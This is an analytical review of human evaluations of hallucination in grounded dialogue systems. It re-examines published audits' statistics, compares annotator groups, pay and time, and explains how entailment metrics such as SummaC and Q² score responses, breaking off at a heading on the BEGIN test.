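(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

which gives 0.1% to 2.8%. The true rate could therefore be several times higher or lower than the published one. If it were exactly 0.5%, about 37% of samples of 200 would contain no uncooperative response at all. And if a sample contains none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

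CTRL's uncooperative rate on TopicalChat was 20.7%, and sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap between that and the human rate. But the ratio of the two rates, about 40 to 1, is very imprecise, because one more uncooperative human response would have halved it.

Some of the samples also did not contain exactly 200 responses. If they had, every share would be a multiple of 0.5%, and many of the published shares are not. A sample of 197 reproduces the human shares on CMU-DoG and, apart from rounding in one total, the shares for GPT2 and DoHA on Wizard of Wikipedia. The human shares on TopicalChat fit 205 responses, and CTRL's shares fit 198. No sample size between 180 and 220 reproduces all the human shares on Wizard of Wikipedia, so at least one of those shares may contain an error. The calculations below use 200 because a few responses more or fewer barely change the margins.

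### Did the models amplify hallucination?

A difference between two rates is less certain than either rate alone, because both samples contribute error. For independent samples, the interval is

(p̂₁ − p̂₂) ± 1.96 × √(p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/n₁ + p̂₂(1 − p̂₂)/n₂).

Applied to the overall hallucination rates, it gives these differences between each model and the human responses, in percentage points:

| Model | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
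|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | +19.2 ± 8.6 | +15.0 ± 8.5 | +15.1 ± 8.7 |
| DoHA | +6.5 ± 9.3 | +6.0 ± 9.0 | +14.1 ± 8.8 |
| CTRL | −26.0 ± 9.5 | +0.5 ± 9.2 | +1.3 ± 9.4 |

GPT2 hallucinated clearly more than the human speakers on all three datasets, and DoHA did so only on TopicalChat. CTRL hallucinated clearly less than the human speakers on Wizard of Wikipedia, and its rates on the other two datasets are indistinguishable from theirs. Making nine comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm, but the five clear differences remain clear even if every margin of error is widened by about 40% to allow for this.

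DoHA's hallucination rate was higher than the human rate on all three datasets, by an average of 8.9 points with a margin of error of 5.2, so it probably did hallucinate more overall. The audit can't show this for Wizard of Wikipedia alone, because the difference there is within the margin of error, but that isn't evidence that the two rates are equal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6.5 points on that dataset, researchers would need about 840 human responses and 840 from the model.

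Dziri and colleagues note that CTRL is an exception on Wizard of Wikipedia, but they conclude that the models amplify hallucination, including those designed to reduce it. For CTRL, the only evidence of amplification is a difference of one response on CMU-DoG and two or three on TopicalChat.

The human responses came from training data and the model responses from test data, which is another weakness that a larger sample would not fix. Training data is a reasonable baseline for checking whether a model hallucinates more than the examples it learned from. But if the test conversations were harder to answer from their snippets, people might have hallucinated more there too, and that difficulty would explain some of the rise.

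Labelling the human replies to the same test turns would separate the two effects. It would also make the comparison more precise. Suppose that the model alone hallucinates on b of n turns and the human alone on c. The difference is then (b − c)/n, with a margin of

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

If b were 20 and c were 7 in a sample of 200, the difference would again be 6.5 points, but the margin of error would be 5.0 points instead of 9.3. How much the margin shrinks depends on how often people and models hallucinate on the same turns, for instance because a snippet doesn't help answer the question.

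The audit proposes several causes for amplification. One is exposure bias. During training a model continues text written by people, but in use it continues its own text, so early mistakes can lead to more. Others are noisy training examples, random choices during decoding and patterns learned from internet text. The audit tested none of these causes and used only one decoding setting.

### Another audit of Wizard of Wikipedia

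The AIS study by Rashkin and colleagues also labelled human responses from Wizard of Wikipedia and found only 15.6% of them attributable. The corresponding figure in the 2022 audit is 32.7%, which includes uncooperative responses because AIS does not separate them from other supported ones. The gap is 17 points, with a margin of error of about 8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The samples differed in ways that could account for much of it. Rashkin and colleagues took 200 examples from test conversations on topics that also occur in the training data. To avoid chit-chat, they used only turns where the previous speaker had used a question mark. But people in Wizard of Wikipedia often ask personal questions, which a Wikipedia sentence cannot answer. In one published example, the apprentice comes from Kentucky and asks whether the wizard has been there. The wizard replies that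 they have visited a few times and that their parents are from there, but the snippet gives only the state's official name and location. The filter may therefore have selected the turns where people were most likely to add information that was not in their snippet.

The 2022 audit sampled from all training turns with a selected snippet, whether or not they followed a question. Neither rate is wrong, because the audit's 32.7% describes a broader set of replies than the 15.6%, which describes only replies to questions. The annotators and instructions also differed, so the published figures aren't enough to tell how much of the gap comes from the filter.

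The AIS results for models are a stronger challenge to the claim of amplification:

| Writer | Responses rated | Interpretable | Attributable, of those interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 192 | 100.0% | 15.6% |
| Original Wizard of Wikipedia model | 192 | 84.4% | 19.8% |
| T5 | 189 | 98.4% | 39.8% |
| Dodeca, trained on several dialogue tasks | 183 | 100.0% | 60.1% |
| T5 with control tokens | 185 | 99.5% | 92.4% |

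The numbers in the first column are below 200 because annotators excluded between 4% and 8.5% of each sample as too malformed to judge.

T5 was trained on the same human conversations as GPT2, with no special protection against hallucination, but its responses were attributable more than twice as often as the human ones, a difference of 24 points with a margin of about 9. The human and model responses in this comparison came from the same kind of test turn. Training on hallucinated conversations therefore doesn't always amplify hallucination, though it did with GPT2 under the audit's settings.

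### Fewer hallucinations, less cooperative replies

On Wizard of Wikipedia, CTRL hallucinated less than people, but many of its supported responses did not fit the conversation. Its hallucination rate was 36.0%, against 62.0% for people, and the snippet supported 61.5% of its responses, nearly twice the human share. Annotators labelled 42.0% of all its responses uncooperative, which leaves only 19.5% that were both supported and cooperative. The human figure was 24.1%, and the difference is within sampling error.

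Dziri and colleagues were not surprised that CTRL copied so much from its snippets, sometimes the entire text, because its training encourages word overlap.

On the other two datasets, CTRL's hallucination rate hardly differed from the human rate, but its uncooperative rate was still 13 and 20 points higher. On CMU-DoG, uncooperative responses mostly replaced generic ones. On TopicalChat, they replaced generic and useful responses in about equal numbers, and the share of responses that were both supported and cooperative fell clearly, from 22.9% to 12.1%, with no measurable gain in support.

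In FaithDial's human evaluation, Dziri and colleagues tested whether this drawback is unavoidable. They took 200 responses from each of eight T5-based models, and three people rated each response. As in AIS, raters first decided whether the response made sense without the snippet, then whether the snippet supported it. They scored supported responses from 1 to 4 for cooperativeness and for abstractiveness, which here means expressing the snippet's information in a new way.

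| Model | Trained on | Hallucinated | Cooperativeness | Abstractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Wizard of Wikipedia | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.95 |
| T5 with control tokens | Wizard of Wikipedia | 44.2% | 1.97 | 0.92 |
| T5 | FaithDial | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.43 |
| T5 with control tokens | FaithDial | 20.8% | 2.55 | 1.42 |
| T5 with contrastive training | FaithDial | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.92 |

Contrastive training teaches a model to distinguish supported replies from hallucinated replies to the same turn. Some of the hallucinated replies were ones that people had labeled as hallucinated, and the rest came from a model that was given altered snippets.

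Control tokens again reduced hallucination on Wizard of Wikipedia, but lowered cooperativeness by one point. Training on the edited conversations reduced hallucination much more, by 32.6 points with a margin of 9, and also raised cooperativeness. This fits FaithDial's editing rules, which required relevance and forbade copying. The trade-off between faithfulness and cooperativeness thus depends on what a model learns to imitate. Control tokens made copying an easy way to be faithful, while the edited data contained thousands of faithful replies that also answered the other speaker.

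The improvement was less complete on unfamiliar data. When a T5 trained on FaithDial answered turns from TopicalChat, annotators found hallucinations in 41.0% of its responses, compared with 71.4% for a T5 trained on TopicalChat, but they rated it less cooperative (3.07 against 3.53). On CMU-DoG, training on FaithDial also reduced hallucinations, with a smaller drop in cooperativeness, from 3.43 to 3.29. The FaithDial model had learned from Wikipedia sentences, and both other datasets have much longer snippets.

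The contrastive model's responses also acknowledged more often that the answer was unavailable. On 200 questions whose answers were not in the snippet, annotators judged 83.2% of its responses appropriate, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia with a method that drops the training examples the model fits worst.

Two details of this evaluation are doubtful. The abstractiveness score of 0.92 is below the stated minimum of 1. The paper marks the difference between 20.8% and 19.9% hallucination as statistically significant, although it amounts to about two responses in 200 and the margin of error is nearly 8 points. Comparing replies to the same turns could narrow that margin, but it would be hard to narrow it enough to make such a small difference significant. The evaluation gives good evidence that FaithDial reduced hallucination, but little about which of the models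 trained on it hallucinated least.

### Removing hallucination from a model's weights

Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, tried to subtract the tendency to hallucinate from a trained dialogue model with weights θ₀. They trained a copy of the model further on hallucinated responses to get weights θ₁. For Wizard of Wikipedia, they chose these responses using FaithDial's human labels. The change τ = θ₁ − θ₀ represents what the copy learned from the hallucinated responses, so subtracting it should reduce hallucination.

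Not every weight contributes equally, so the method estimates the importance of each one by its Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the weight affects the model's output. Let f₀ be a weight's importance for ordinary dialogue and f₁ its importance for hallucination, with λ₀ and λ₁ controlling the overall strength of each. The new weight is

θ′ = (λ₀f₀θ₀ − λ₁f₁τ) / (λ₀f₀ + λ₁f₁).

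A weight that matters mostly for ordinary dialogue stays close to its old value, and one that matters mostly for hallucination changes more.

Three graduate students in language processing rated 218 examples. They judged whether the source supported everything in a response, whether the response paraphrased the source or largely copied it, and how cooperative it was on a scale from 1 to 3. A score of 2 meant that the response moved the conversation forward, and a 3 that it also acknowledged the other speaker and asked a follow-up question. The results for Wizard of Wikipedia were:

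| Model | Supported | Cooperativeness | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, without changes | 72.3% | 1.74 | 19% |
| With control tokens | 85.5% | 1.58 | 12% |
| With control tokens and weight removal | 96.8% | 1.50 | 8% |
| With weight removal and training for paraphrase | 75.1% | 1.62 | 25% |

The last column converts the published averages, in which copying scored 1 and paraphrasing scored 2. On this dataset, weight removal with control tokens raised support from 72.3% to 96.8%, a clear gain even if the 218 examples were split between the two datasets in the evaluation. But more than nine in ten of its responses were largely copied, and cooperativeness fell. The version that Daheim and colleagues trained to paraphrase still largely copied the source in about 75% of its responses, compared with 81% for the unchanged model. That difference and its 2.8-point gain in support are both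 within sampling error.

On DSTC9, a customer-service dataset, weight removal with control tokens raised support from 89.7% to 98.0% and lowered cooperativeness from 2.83 to 2.50. The cooperativeness scores are much higher than those for Wizard of Wikipedia, partly because the human replies in DSTC9 always end with a follow-up question, which counts toward the top rating. Annotators agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.61 for support, 0.51 for cooperativeness and 0.53 for paraphrasing.

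These three evaluations used different definitions of cooperativeness, so their scores can't be compared, but the direction of the effect is more informative. Methods that pushed a model to follow its snippet more closely usually made it less cooperative. The clearest exception came from data in which people had rewritten replies to be both supported and relevant.

### More recent models

The closest recent equivalent to the 2022 audit is the human evaluation in *MTRAG* (2025), the benchmark behind the SemEval competition. It covers conversations that average nearly eight turns, with passages from Wikipedia, financial forums, government pages and technical documentation. Annotators saw the conversation, the relevant passages and three unlabelled answers in random order: a human-edited reference answer, one from GPT-4o and one from Llama 3.1 405B. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 4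 on several qualities. These are the average scores on the 152 tasks with at least a partial answer in the passages:

| Answer | Faithfulness | Appropriateness | Naturalness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Both models gave replies that suited the conversation as well as the reference answers did but were less faithful to the passages, which is the opposite of CTRL's weakness.

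These averages can't be converted into a hallucination rate. An average of 3.5 could mean that half the answers had a minor fault and scored 3, or that one in six was entirely unfaithful and scored 1, with the rest perfect in either case. The five labels of the 2022 audit would distinguish these cases.

The 159 tasks in the full evaluation also contain less information than 159 independent ones, because they come from only 20 conversations. Tasks from the same conversation share a topic and often a set of passages, so their errors may be similar. If m is the number of tasks per conversation and ρ is the correlation between them, the effective sample size is approximately

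n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With eight tasks per conversation and a correlation (ρ) of only 0.1 between tasks in the same conversation, 159 tasks give about as much information as 94 independent ones. The true correlation could be higher, since the counts in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* imply about 0.56 for two exchanges in the same conversation. The 2022 audit largely avoided this problem by sampling individual responses from thousands of conversations.

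GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are 2024 models. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark with 666 harder tasks and tested newer models. No model handled unanswerable questions well in the earlier work, but DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models often said that they did not know. Most models still tended to guess what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking. The researchers used automatic judges that they had compared with human ratings, so these results are not a new human audit.

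Two smaller human evaluations cover other uses of supplied documents. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the legal dispute over TikTok. One of the researchers checked every sentence of the 40 responses and found hallucinations in 12 responses (30%). The Wilson interval for this rate is 18% to 45%.

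The differences between the tools are even less certain. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, but the last figure is 2 responses out of 15, with an interval from 4% to 38%. If all three tools were equally reliable, NotebookLM would still do this well or better about 7% of the time. Hagar and colleagues themselves describe the findings as directional. (Their results also seem to swap the sample sizes of ChatGPT and Gemini, which doesn't affect the rates.)

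The audits' examples are more informative than their percentages. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often they added an unsupported description of a document, such as its intended audience, or stated a senator's opinion as fact. An annotator looking for the kind of life stories GPT2 invented could easily miss errors like these.

*The Coverage Illusion* (2026) reports a much better result for a retrieval system already in use. Three annotators rated 100 responses, which averaged 4.78 out of 5 for faithfulness but only 4.18 for relevance. By contrast, *HalluHard* (2026), a multi-turn benchmark designed to be difficult, reports average hallucination rates of 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 30.2% for the same model with web search. The tasks, units and definitions differ too much for any of these figures to be taken as the current hallucination rate for grounded dialogue.

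A new audit of a reliable system would need a larger sample than the 2022 audit. If annotators found 6 hallucinations in 200 responses, the rate would be 3%, with a Wilson interval from 1.4% to 6.4%. This result would show that the system was far better than GPT2, but would not be enough to rank it against a close competitor. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 3% from one of 2%, researchers would need to label about 3,800 responses from each system.

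## Who the annotators are and what their work costs

An audit that compares two good systems may need people to read and label thousands of responses. For grounded dialogue, researchers have labelled responses themselves or used students, crowd workers and full-time annotators. These groups differed in education, training, practice and how closely anyone checked their work, so it is hard to tell which of these differences affected the labels.

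### Four groups of annotators

| Study | Annotators | Preparation | Amount labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 audit, first round | Two students with a linguistics background | Discussions with the researchers, written justifications for 50 responses | 12 sets of about 200 responses |
| 2022 audit, second round | Four Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and Canada | A 14-question test, a pilot of about 50 tasks, feedback by email | 4,000 responses |
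| AIS | Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad with no background in linguistics | A pilot of 50 to 100 items with written justifications, then several rounds of feedback | Thousands of judgements on dialogue, summaries and tables |
| Q² | Three of the paper's authors | They had designed the task | 1,088 responses |

The main text of the audit calls the two students "linguists" and "experts", and only an appendix says they were students. Dziri and colleagues also used the students' written justifications when they designed the questions for the crowd workers, so the second round is not a fully independent check on the first.

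Dziri and colleagues also trained the crowd workers. During the pilot, they inspected each worker's answers, emailed corrections and removed workers who did poorly. They then released the main task in batches of about 400, checked samples every day and blocked workers who kept making the same mistakes. If each response in the main round received one label, the four remaining workers labelled about 1,000 each on average, far more Wizard of Wikipedia responses than either student did. The audit therefore compares two small groups trained by the same researchers, although it calls the crowd workers non-experts.

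The AIS annotators worked under a project manager and collected cases they found difficult. Rashkin and colleagues decided these cases and added the recurring ones to the guidelines. A project lead on the annotators' team also checked samples of finished work. The lead checked 4% of the dialogue judgements and approved 99% of that sample, and checked 26% of the judgements on descriptions of tables and approved 96%. Rashkin and colleagues consider the 96% rate more representative, since the approval rate tended to fall as the share of checked work rose.

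Authors who label their own data need no training, but they have a stake in the result. Honovich and colleagues used their own labels to test a metric they had invented. Nothing suggests that this biased their labeling, but using annotators who knew nothing about the metric would have removed the doubt.

For their study of assistants that leave a prescribed workflow, Burdisso and colleagues instead recruited volunteers who had not helped to build the dataset. To check the volunteers' reliability, they showed them some unaltered conversations with false descriptions of what had gone wrong. They would have excluded anyone who accepted more than half of these descriptions, but nobody accepted that many. An audit of grounded dialogue could include similar test items, such as a copy of the snippet with one invented clause.

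### The gap between the students and the crowd workers

The students found hallucinations in 62.0% of 200 human responses from Wizard of Wikipedia, and the crowd workers found them in 74.4% of 4,000. Dziri and colleagues say that the students' results generalize to the larger sample. The main finding does, since both groups labelled most responses as hallucinated, but the gap of 12.4 percentage points is about 3.5 times its standard error. If both groups had applied the labels in the same way, random sampling would produce a gap this large less than 0.1% of the time.

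The audit doesn't explain the gap. The crowd workers may have been quicker to treat conversational remarks as unsupported information. They were also told, in the heading above their questions, that their answers would determine whether the response needed an edit, which could have encouraged them to look for faults. With only four workers, one person's habits also affect the overall rate. If one of them labelled a quarter of the responses and marked hallucinations at a rate 20 points above the others', the overall rate would rise by five points.

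FaithDial's ten workers, who had passed a 20-question test, provide a second crowd estimate. They found hallucinations in 71.4% of the roughly 25,000 original wizard responses, which is much closer to the first crowd estimate than to the students' figure. However, the two crowd projects shared researchers and most of their questions, and may have shared workers, so their similar results don't show that the crowd was right. Laziness probably doesn't explain the high rate, because FaithDial paid by the task and workers usually didn't have to rewrite a response they had labelled faithful.

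The simplest way to investigate the gap would be to have both groups label the same responses. The crowd workers had already labelled 500 responses three times each to measure agreement. At the speeds reported for AIS, the two students would have needed about 20 to 40 hours in total to label the same 500. Without such a comparison, the crowd estimate's margin of error of about 1.4 points is misleadingly small, because it leaves out how much the rate depends on who labels the responses.

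### What expertise adds

In the audit, the group with more linguistic training found fewer hallucinations, but in the AIS study the experts were stricter than ordinary annotators. Those experts were two of the paper's authors, who labelled 50 answers from QReCC and 50 news summaries. They worked separately, then discussed their labels until they agreed, and could mark a case as acceptable either way.

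| Question | Agreement between annotators | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| QReCC: is the answer interpretable? | 96% | 81% |
| QReCC: is it attributable? | 89% | 78% |
| Summaries: is the summary interpretable? | 80% | 60% |
| Summaries: is it attributable? | 89% | 86% |

The annotators agreed with one another more than with the experts on every question. Most disagreements with the experts involved vague text, which the experts tended to reject and the annotators tended to accept. In one example, an answer says John Mayer created a charitable fund, but the source credits only "mayer". The annotators accepted the answer, while the experts rejected it because the source might have meant someone else. The experts were following the instruction to be strict, but most readers would probably agree with the annotators.

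Rashkin and colleagues suggest that their experts' expertise may have come from education, familiarity with the definitions, or the chance to discuss cases without time pressure. They don't claim that the experts had more practice at the task. The comparison can't separate these advantages, and it doesn't include Wizard of Wikipedia. Any annotators with enough time to discuss difficult cases might get some of the same benefit.

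Professional linguists can misapply a definition too. Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) hired professional linguistic annotators for *TofuEval* to judge summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings. The annotators attended a practice session and received individual feedback after several pilot rounds, but they still agreed much less than the audit's students on whether a sentence was supported. The transcripts were 800 to 1,200 words long, which must have made the task harder. The annotators' written explanations also showed that some had misunderstood the definition and marked sentences as factually inconsistent because the summary was incomplete or didn't address the topic.

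Tang and colleagues used these explanations to remove false alarms from the final dataset. Annotators wrote explanations only for sentences they considered inconsistent, so this review could not recover errors they had missed. In a later study of the same meeting summaries, *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), professional linguists looked for sentences too ambiguous to evaluate and described the problem. Two experts then reviewed both annotators' answers and made the final decision, so each label took four people's time.

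Subject knowledge doesn't guarantee better labels either. Cecil and Freedman compared the first-pass labels on chatbots' medical answers with the later decisions of general practitioners. AI researchers had found 37% of the errors, students in medical training 22% and medical professionals only 12%. The groups labelled different, non-random subsets, so this is not a reliable ranking. Part of the difference may be because the researchers and students had to find at least one source for each answer, while the medical professionals could rely on memory.

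In grounded dialogue, every annotator has the snippet, so they need less subject knowledge, and it could even distract them. Someone who knows that Justin Timberlake is in *The Social Network* may accept the claim without noticing that the snippet doesn't mention him. Clear instructions and feedback on real cases are probably more useful than a degree, although none of these studies tests that directly.

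### Pay and time

Few studies of grounded dialogue report both pay and time, but related work gives some idea of the usual range. In *TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), people rated emotional-support conversations and checked single responses for hallucinations. Three other studies cover different kinds of text. Students labeled narratives in documents for *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), crowd workers labeled metaphors for *Not all ANIMALs are equal* (2026), and *When Reviews Disagree* (2026) covers contradictions between scientific peer reviews.

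| Study | Annotators | Hourly pay | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 audit | Crowd workers | $18–20 | Not reported |
| FaithDial | Crowd workers | $17–18, apparently before bonuses | 6 minutes per task, including editing |
| AIS | Full-time annotators | Not reported | 73 to 375 seconds per dialogue response |
| Burdisso and colleagues | Volunteers | None | About 86 seconds per conversation |
| Tang and colleagues, *TofuEval* | Professional linguistic annotators | "Competitive" | 36 minutes for five summaries on one topic |
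| Sui and colleagues | Workers from a crowdsourcing platform | $25 | About 10 hours for 50 conversations and 50 single responses |
| Cecil and Freedman | Students and medical professionals | Above $18 | Not reported |
| | Fact-checkers | $30 | Not reported |
| | General practitioners | $130 | Not reported |
| *From Variance to Invariance* | Students | €18.30 | 4 or 10 minutes per document, as planned |
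| *Not all ANIMALs are equal* | Crowd workers | £12 | Up to 45 minutes for 50 labels |
| *When Reviews Disagree* | Annotators on a doctoral assistant's wage | Not reported | 30 to 40 minutes per pair of reviews |

FaithDial paid $1.70 per task, plus a bonus of $35 to $40 for every 100 successfully completed tasks. At ten tasks an hour, a worker who received the full bonus earned $20.50 to $21 an hour, of which $17 was base pay. If each task covered one wizard response, the whole dataset took about 2,500 hours and cost roughly $52,000, excluding platform fees, pilot rounds and repeated work. Dziri and colleagues edited only 44% of the eligible training conversations, and they cite their limited budget as the reason their training set is smaller than the original.

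In the AIS pilot, dialogue items took an average of 375 seconds each, but annotators also had to justify their ratings in writing. Without justifications, the average was 137 seconds at the start of the main work and 73 seconds by the end. Practice probably explains the drop from 137 to 73 seconds, since annotators were no longer writing justifications. Longer sources took more time even for experienced annotators, who averaged 264 seconds on summaries and 194 seconds on tables.

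The volunteers in the study by Burdisso and colleagues made 526 judgements in about 12.6 hours. They took a median of 1.4 minutes per conversation, less than the 2.5 the researchers had planned for, even though a typical conversation had 15 to 20 turns and came with up to three questions. Most volunteers worked with only one workflow, so they didn't have to keep learning new instructions. An audit could save time in a similar way by giving each annotator several responses about the same film or topic.

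Written explanations and longer texts make the work much slower. At 36 minutes each, the 300 annotations in the first part of TofuEval would take 180 hours. They cover 3,966 summary sentences, so each sentence would take about 2.7 minutes. This time includes rating relevance and classifying topics, but not the second set of labels that Tang and colleagues collected for part of the data.

### An estimate for the 2022 audit

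Dziri and colleagues don't report the students' pay or hours, but the AIS times allow a rough estimate. If both students labelled all 200 responses in each of the audit's twelve sets, they made 12 × 200 × 2 = 4,800 judgements. The table shows what this work would cost at several possible speeds if the students earned the crowd workers' pay of $18 to $20 an hour.

| Assumption | Judgements | Hours | Cost of labelling |
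|---|---|---|---|
| AIS dialogue speeds for every response (73–137 seconds) | 4,800 | 100–180 | $1,800–3,600 |
| AIS summary speeds for CMU-DoG and TopicalChat (264–308 seconds) | 4,800 | 270–330 | $4,900–6,600 |
| AIS pilot speed for every response, with justifications (375 seconds) | 4,800 | 500 | $9,000–10,000 |
| 1,000 responses per set at AIS dialogue speeds | 24,000 | 490–910 | $8,800–18,200 |

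The first row is probably too low, because the AIS annotators answered two yes-or-no questions, while the students chose among five labels and also coded what kind of utterance each response was. Eight of the twelve sets had snippets averaging more than 200 words, so the second row uses the slower speeds for them. Those speeds may be too slow, since the sources for the AIS summaries were whole news articles.

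The estimate could also be too high. The audit reports the students' agreement only for the human responses, so they may have divided the model responses between them. In that case they made about 3,000 judgements, which would take 60 to 115 hours at the AIS speeds for dialogue.

The last row shows the cost of greater precision. A margin of error of three percentage points requires about 1,000 responses per set, compared with the roughly 380 that Burdisso and colleagues calculated for a margin of five points. Labelling every response twice is expensive, and a second label on the same response improves the estimated rate much less than a label on a new one. Researchers could label all 1,000 responses once and 200 of them a second time to measure agreement, which would take 1,200 judgements per set instead of 2,000.

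The 12.4-point gap between the students and the crowd workers is almost twice the margin of error on the students' 200 responses, so a larger sample would not resolve it. Part of any extra budget would be better spent on having different groups label the same items.

### Training, supervision and scarce experts

These estimates cover labelling time only. Sui and colleagues gave each annotator two hours of training, including 20 practice conversations, before about ten hours of evaluation. Training added about a fifth to the time per person. It takes about as long however much an annotator later does, so it takes up a larger share of the budget in a small audit. At the AIS pilot speed, the audit's students would have needed about ten hours in total to write justifications for 50 responses each.

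Supervision continues throughout labelling. In FaithDial, a linguistics student checked an average of ten tasks per worker every day. With ten workers, that is about 100 tasks a day, which would take two to four hours at the speed annotators labelled dialogue in AIS. The project also ran several preparatory rounds over several months. Researchers also spend time writing feedback and deciding difficult cases, but none of these studies reports the cost of that time.

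Dziri and colleagues rejected poor work in the audit's main round, and Mechanical Turk does not require requesters to pay for rejected tasks, so some workers may have gone unpaid. Some of the conversations could also contain racist or abusive language, so each task carried a warning about emotional distress and a note that workers could skip it.

Some projects also need annotators who are hard to find. For *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in legal AI agents, two experts worked four to six hours a day for 21 days, or 170 to 250 person-hours in total. This is not much more than the lowest estimate for the audit, but a project that needs lawyers or doctors can't easily add annotators to finish sooner. General practitioners also cost about seven times the minimum Cecil and Freedman paid their students. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), which includes dialogue summaries, used two native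 speakers with at least a bachelor's degree for each language, so every additional language meant recruiting and training another pair.

High labour costs encourage researchers to use automatic labels. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) compares its method with RAGTruth, a dataset of hallucinated passages whose professional annotators earned $25 an hour. The 2025 paper used GPT-4o for its own labels at an estimated cost of $535, which would pay for about 21 hours of annotation at RAGTruth's rate.

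## Automatic entailment metrics tested against human labels

Labelling 2,000 responses takes a person about 40 hours at 73 seconds each, the fastest average in the AIS study. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, scored 2,000 responses with an NLI model on a laptop in about nine minutes. Such metrics usually score supported responses higher than unsupported ones, but they are much less reliable at deciding whether a particular response contains an unsupported detail, which is what human annotators label.

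### How three metrics score a response

In an example from Honovich and colleagues, the snippet states that coffee is slightly acidic and that its caffeine has a stimulating effect on humans. A dialogue system replied, "coffee is very acidic. it has stimulating effects on humans." Under the 2022 audit's questions, this is a partial hallucination because the snippet supports the second sentence but not the first.

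The simplest metric gives an NLI model the snippet as the premise and the whole response as the hypothesis. The model returns three probabilities that add up to 1, for entailment, contradiction and neutral, and the metric uses the first as its score:

score = P(entailment | snippet, response)

Because the first sentence is unsupported, a good model should give this reply a low entailment score. It might assign 0.05 to entailment, 0.75 to contradiction and 0.20 to neutral (illustrative numbers). The 0.05 is correct, but it doesn't distinguish this reply, half of which was fine, from a full hallucination, which could get the same score.

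SummaC, a metric designed for summaries, works sentence by sentence. As *TRUE* describes it, SummaC splits both texts into sentences and runs an NLI model on every pair. For each response sentence rᵢ, it keeps the highest entailment probability from any snippet sentence kⱼ, then averages over the n response sentences:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ P(entailment | kⱼ, rᵢ)

If the two sentences about coffee score 0.05 and 0.95, the reply gets 0.50. Splitting the text shortens each comparison but removes context. The second sentence begins with "it", and the model's input no longer includes the sentence that explains the pronoun. SummaC also works less well when the evidence is spread over several sentences. If one sentence gives George Harrison's date of birth and another gives the release date of his album, neither sentence alone entails his age at the release.

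Q², the metric by Honovich and colleagues, replaces the single comparison with a series of questions:

1. Mark the named entities and noun phrases in the response.
2. For each phrase, generate a question that the phrase should answer.
3. Answer the question from the response itself, and discard it if the answer is not the original phrase. Also discard questions that have "I" or "you" as the subject or contain "my" or "your".
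4. Answer the remaining questions from the snippet. The question-answering model may also find that there is no answer.
5. Score each pair of answers. Identical answers get 1 and a missing answer gets 0. For other pairs, an NLI model compares the answers, with 1 for entailment and 0 for contradiction. If the result is neutral, the score is the word overlap between the answers.
6. Average the scores.

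The NLI model in step 5 allows for different wording, so "LA" can match "Los Angeles" as the place where the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed.

For the coffee reply, one generated question was "What is very acidic?" The model found no answer in the snippet, so this question scored 0. The other two rows below are plausible questions about the second sentence, not published output.

| Question | Answer from the reply | Answer from the snippet | Score |
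|---|---|---|---|
| What is very acidic? | coffee | No answer | 0 |
| What effects does it have on humans? | stimulating effects | a stimulating effect | 1 |
| Who does it have stimulating effects on? | humans | humans | 1 |

The average is 0.67. Honovich and colleagues treated scores above 0.5 as consistent, so the reply would pass even though Q² had detected the error.

Q² also detected the error by luck. The wrong word is "very", which is not a noun phrase, so Q² generates no question about how acidic coffee is. It detected the error only because the question it did generate repeated "very". If the question-answering model had answered "coffee" despite that word, the reply would have received a perfect score.

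### Averages and single errors

If one of a response's m questions scores 0 and the rest score 1, its Q² score is (m − 1)/m, which is 0.50 for two questions, 0.80 for five and 0.90 for ten. An invented detail therefore becomes harder to detect as the number of accurate details in the response grows. SummaC has the same problem, with sentences in place of questions.

*TRUE* found subtle inconsistencies in 21 of 180 difficult examples. In one, a news report said police had questioned a French politician and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work. The summary said the claims were that she had worked illegally. Q² gave the summary a high score because most of the questions it generated had the same answer in both texts.

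One possible remedy is to use the lowest score instead of the average. The coffee reply would then get 0.05 from SummaC and 0 from Q². But one mistake by the metric would then be enough to reject a good response. If the metric wrongly rejects 5% of supported sentences and its errors are independent, a fully supported response of ten sentences passes only about 60% of the time. In a test on summaries, Faujdar and Kadvani classified 58.8% correctly with the minimum and 63.5% with the average.

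Newer systems still differ on this point. *HalluScan* (2026) splits a response into claims and averages their entailment probabilities, so one unsupported claim among ten can raise the hallucination score by only 0.1. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) scores each claim c separately against all parts k of the source:

score(c) = maxₖ P(entailment | k, c) − maxₖ P(contradiction | k, c)

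A single contradicting passage can make this score negative, which would help with "very acidic". The score helps less with a claim the source never mentions, such as Justin Timberlake's role in *The Social Network*, because both terms would be near zero. The decision then depends on how much positive support the system requires.

### The test on BEGIN

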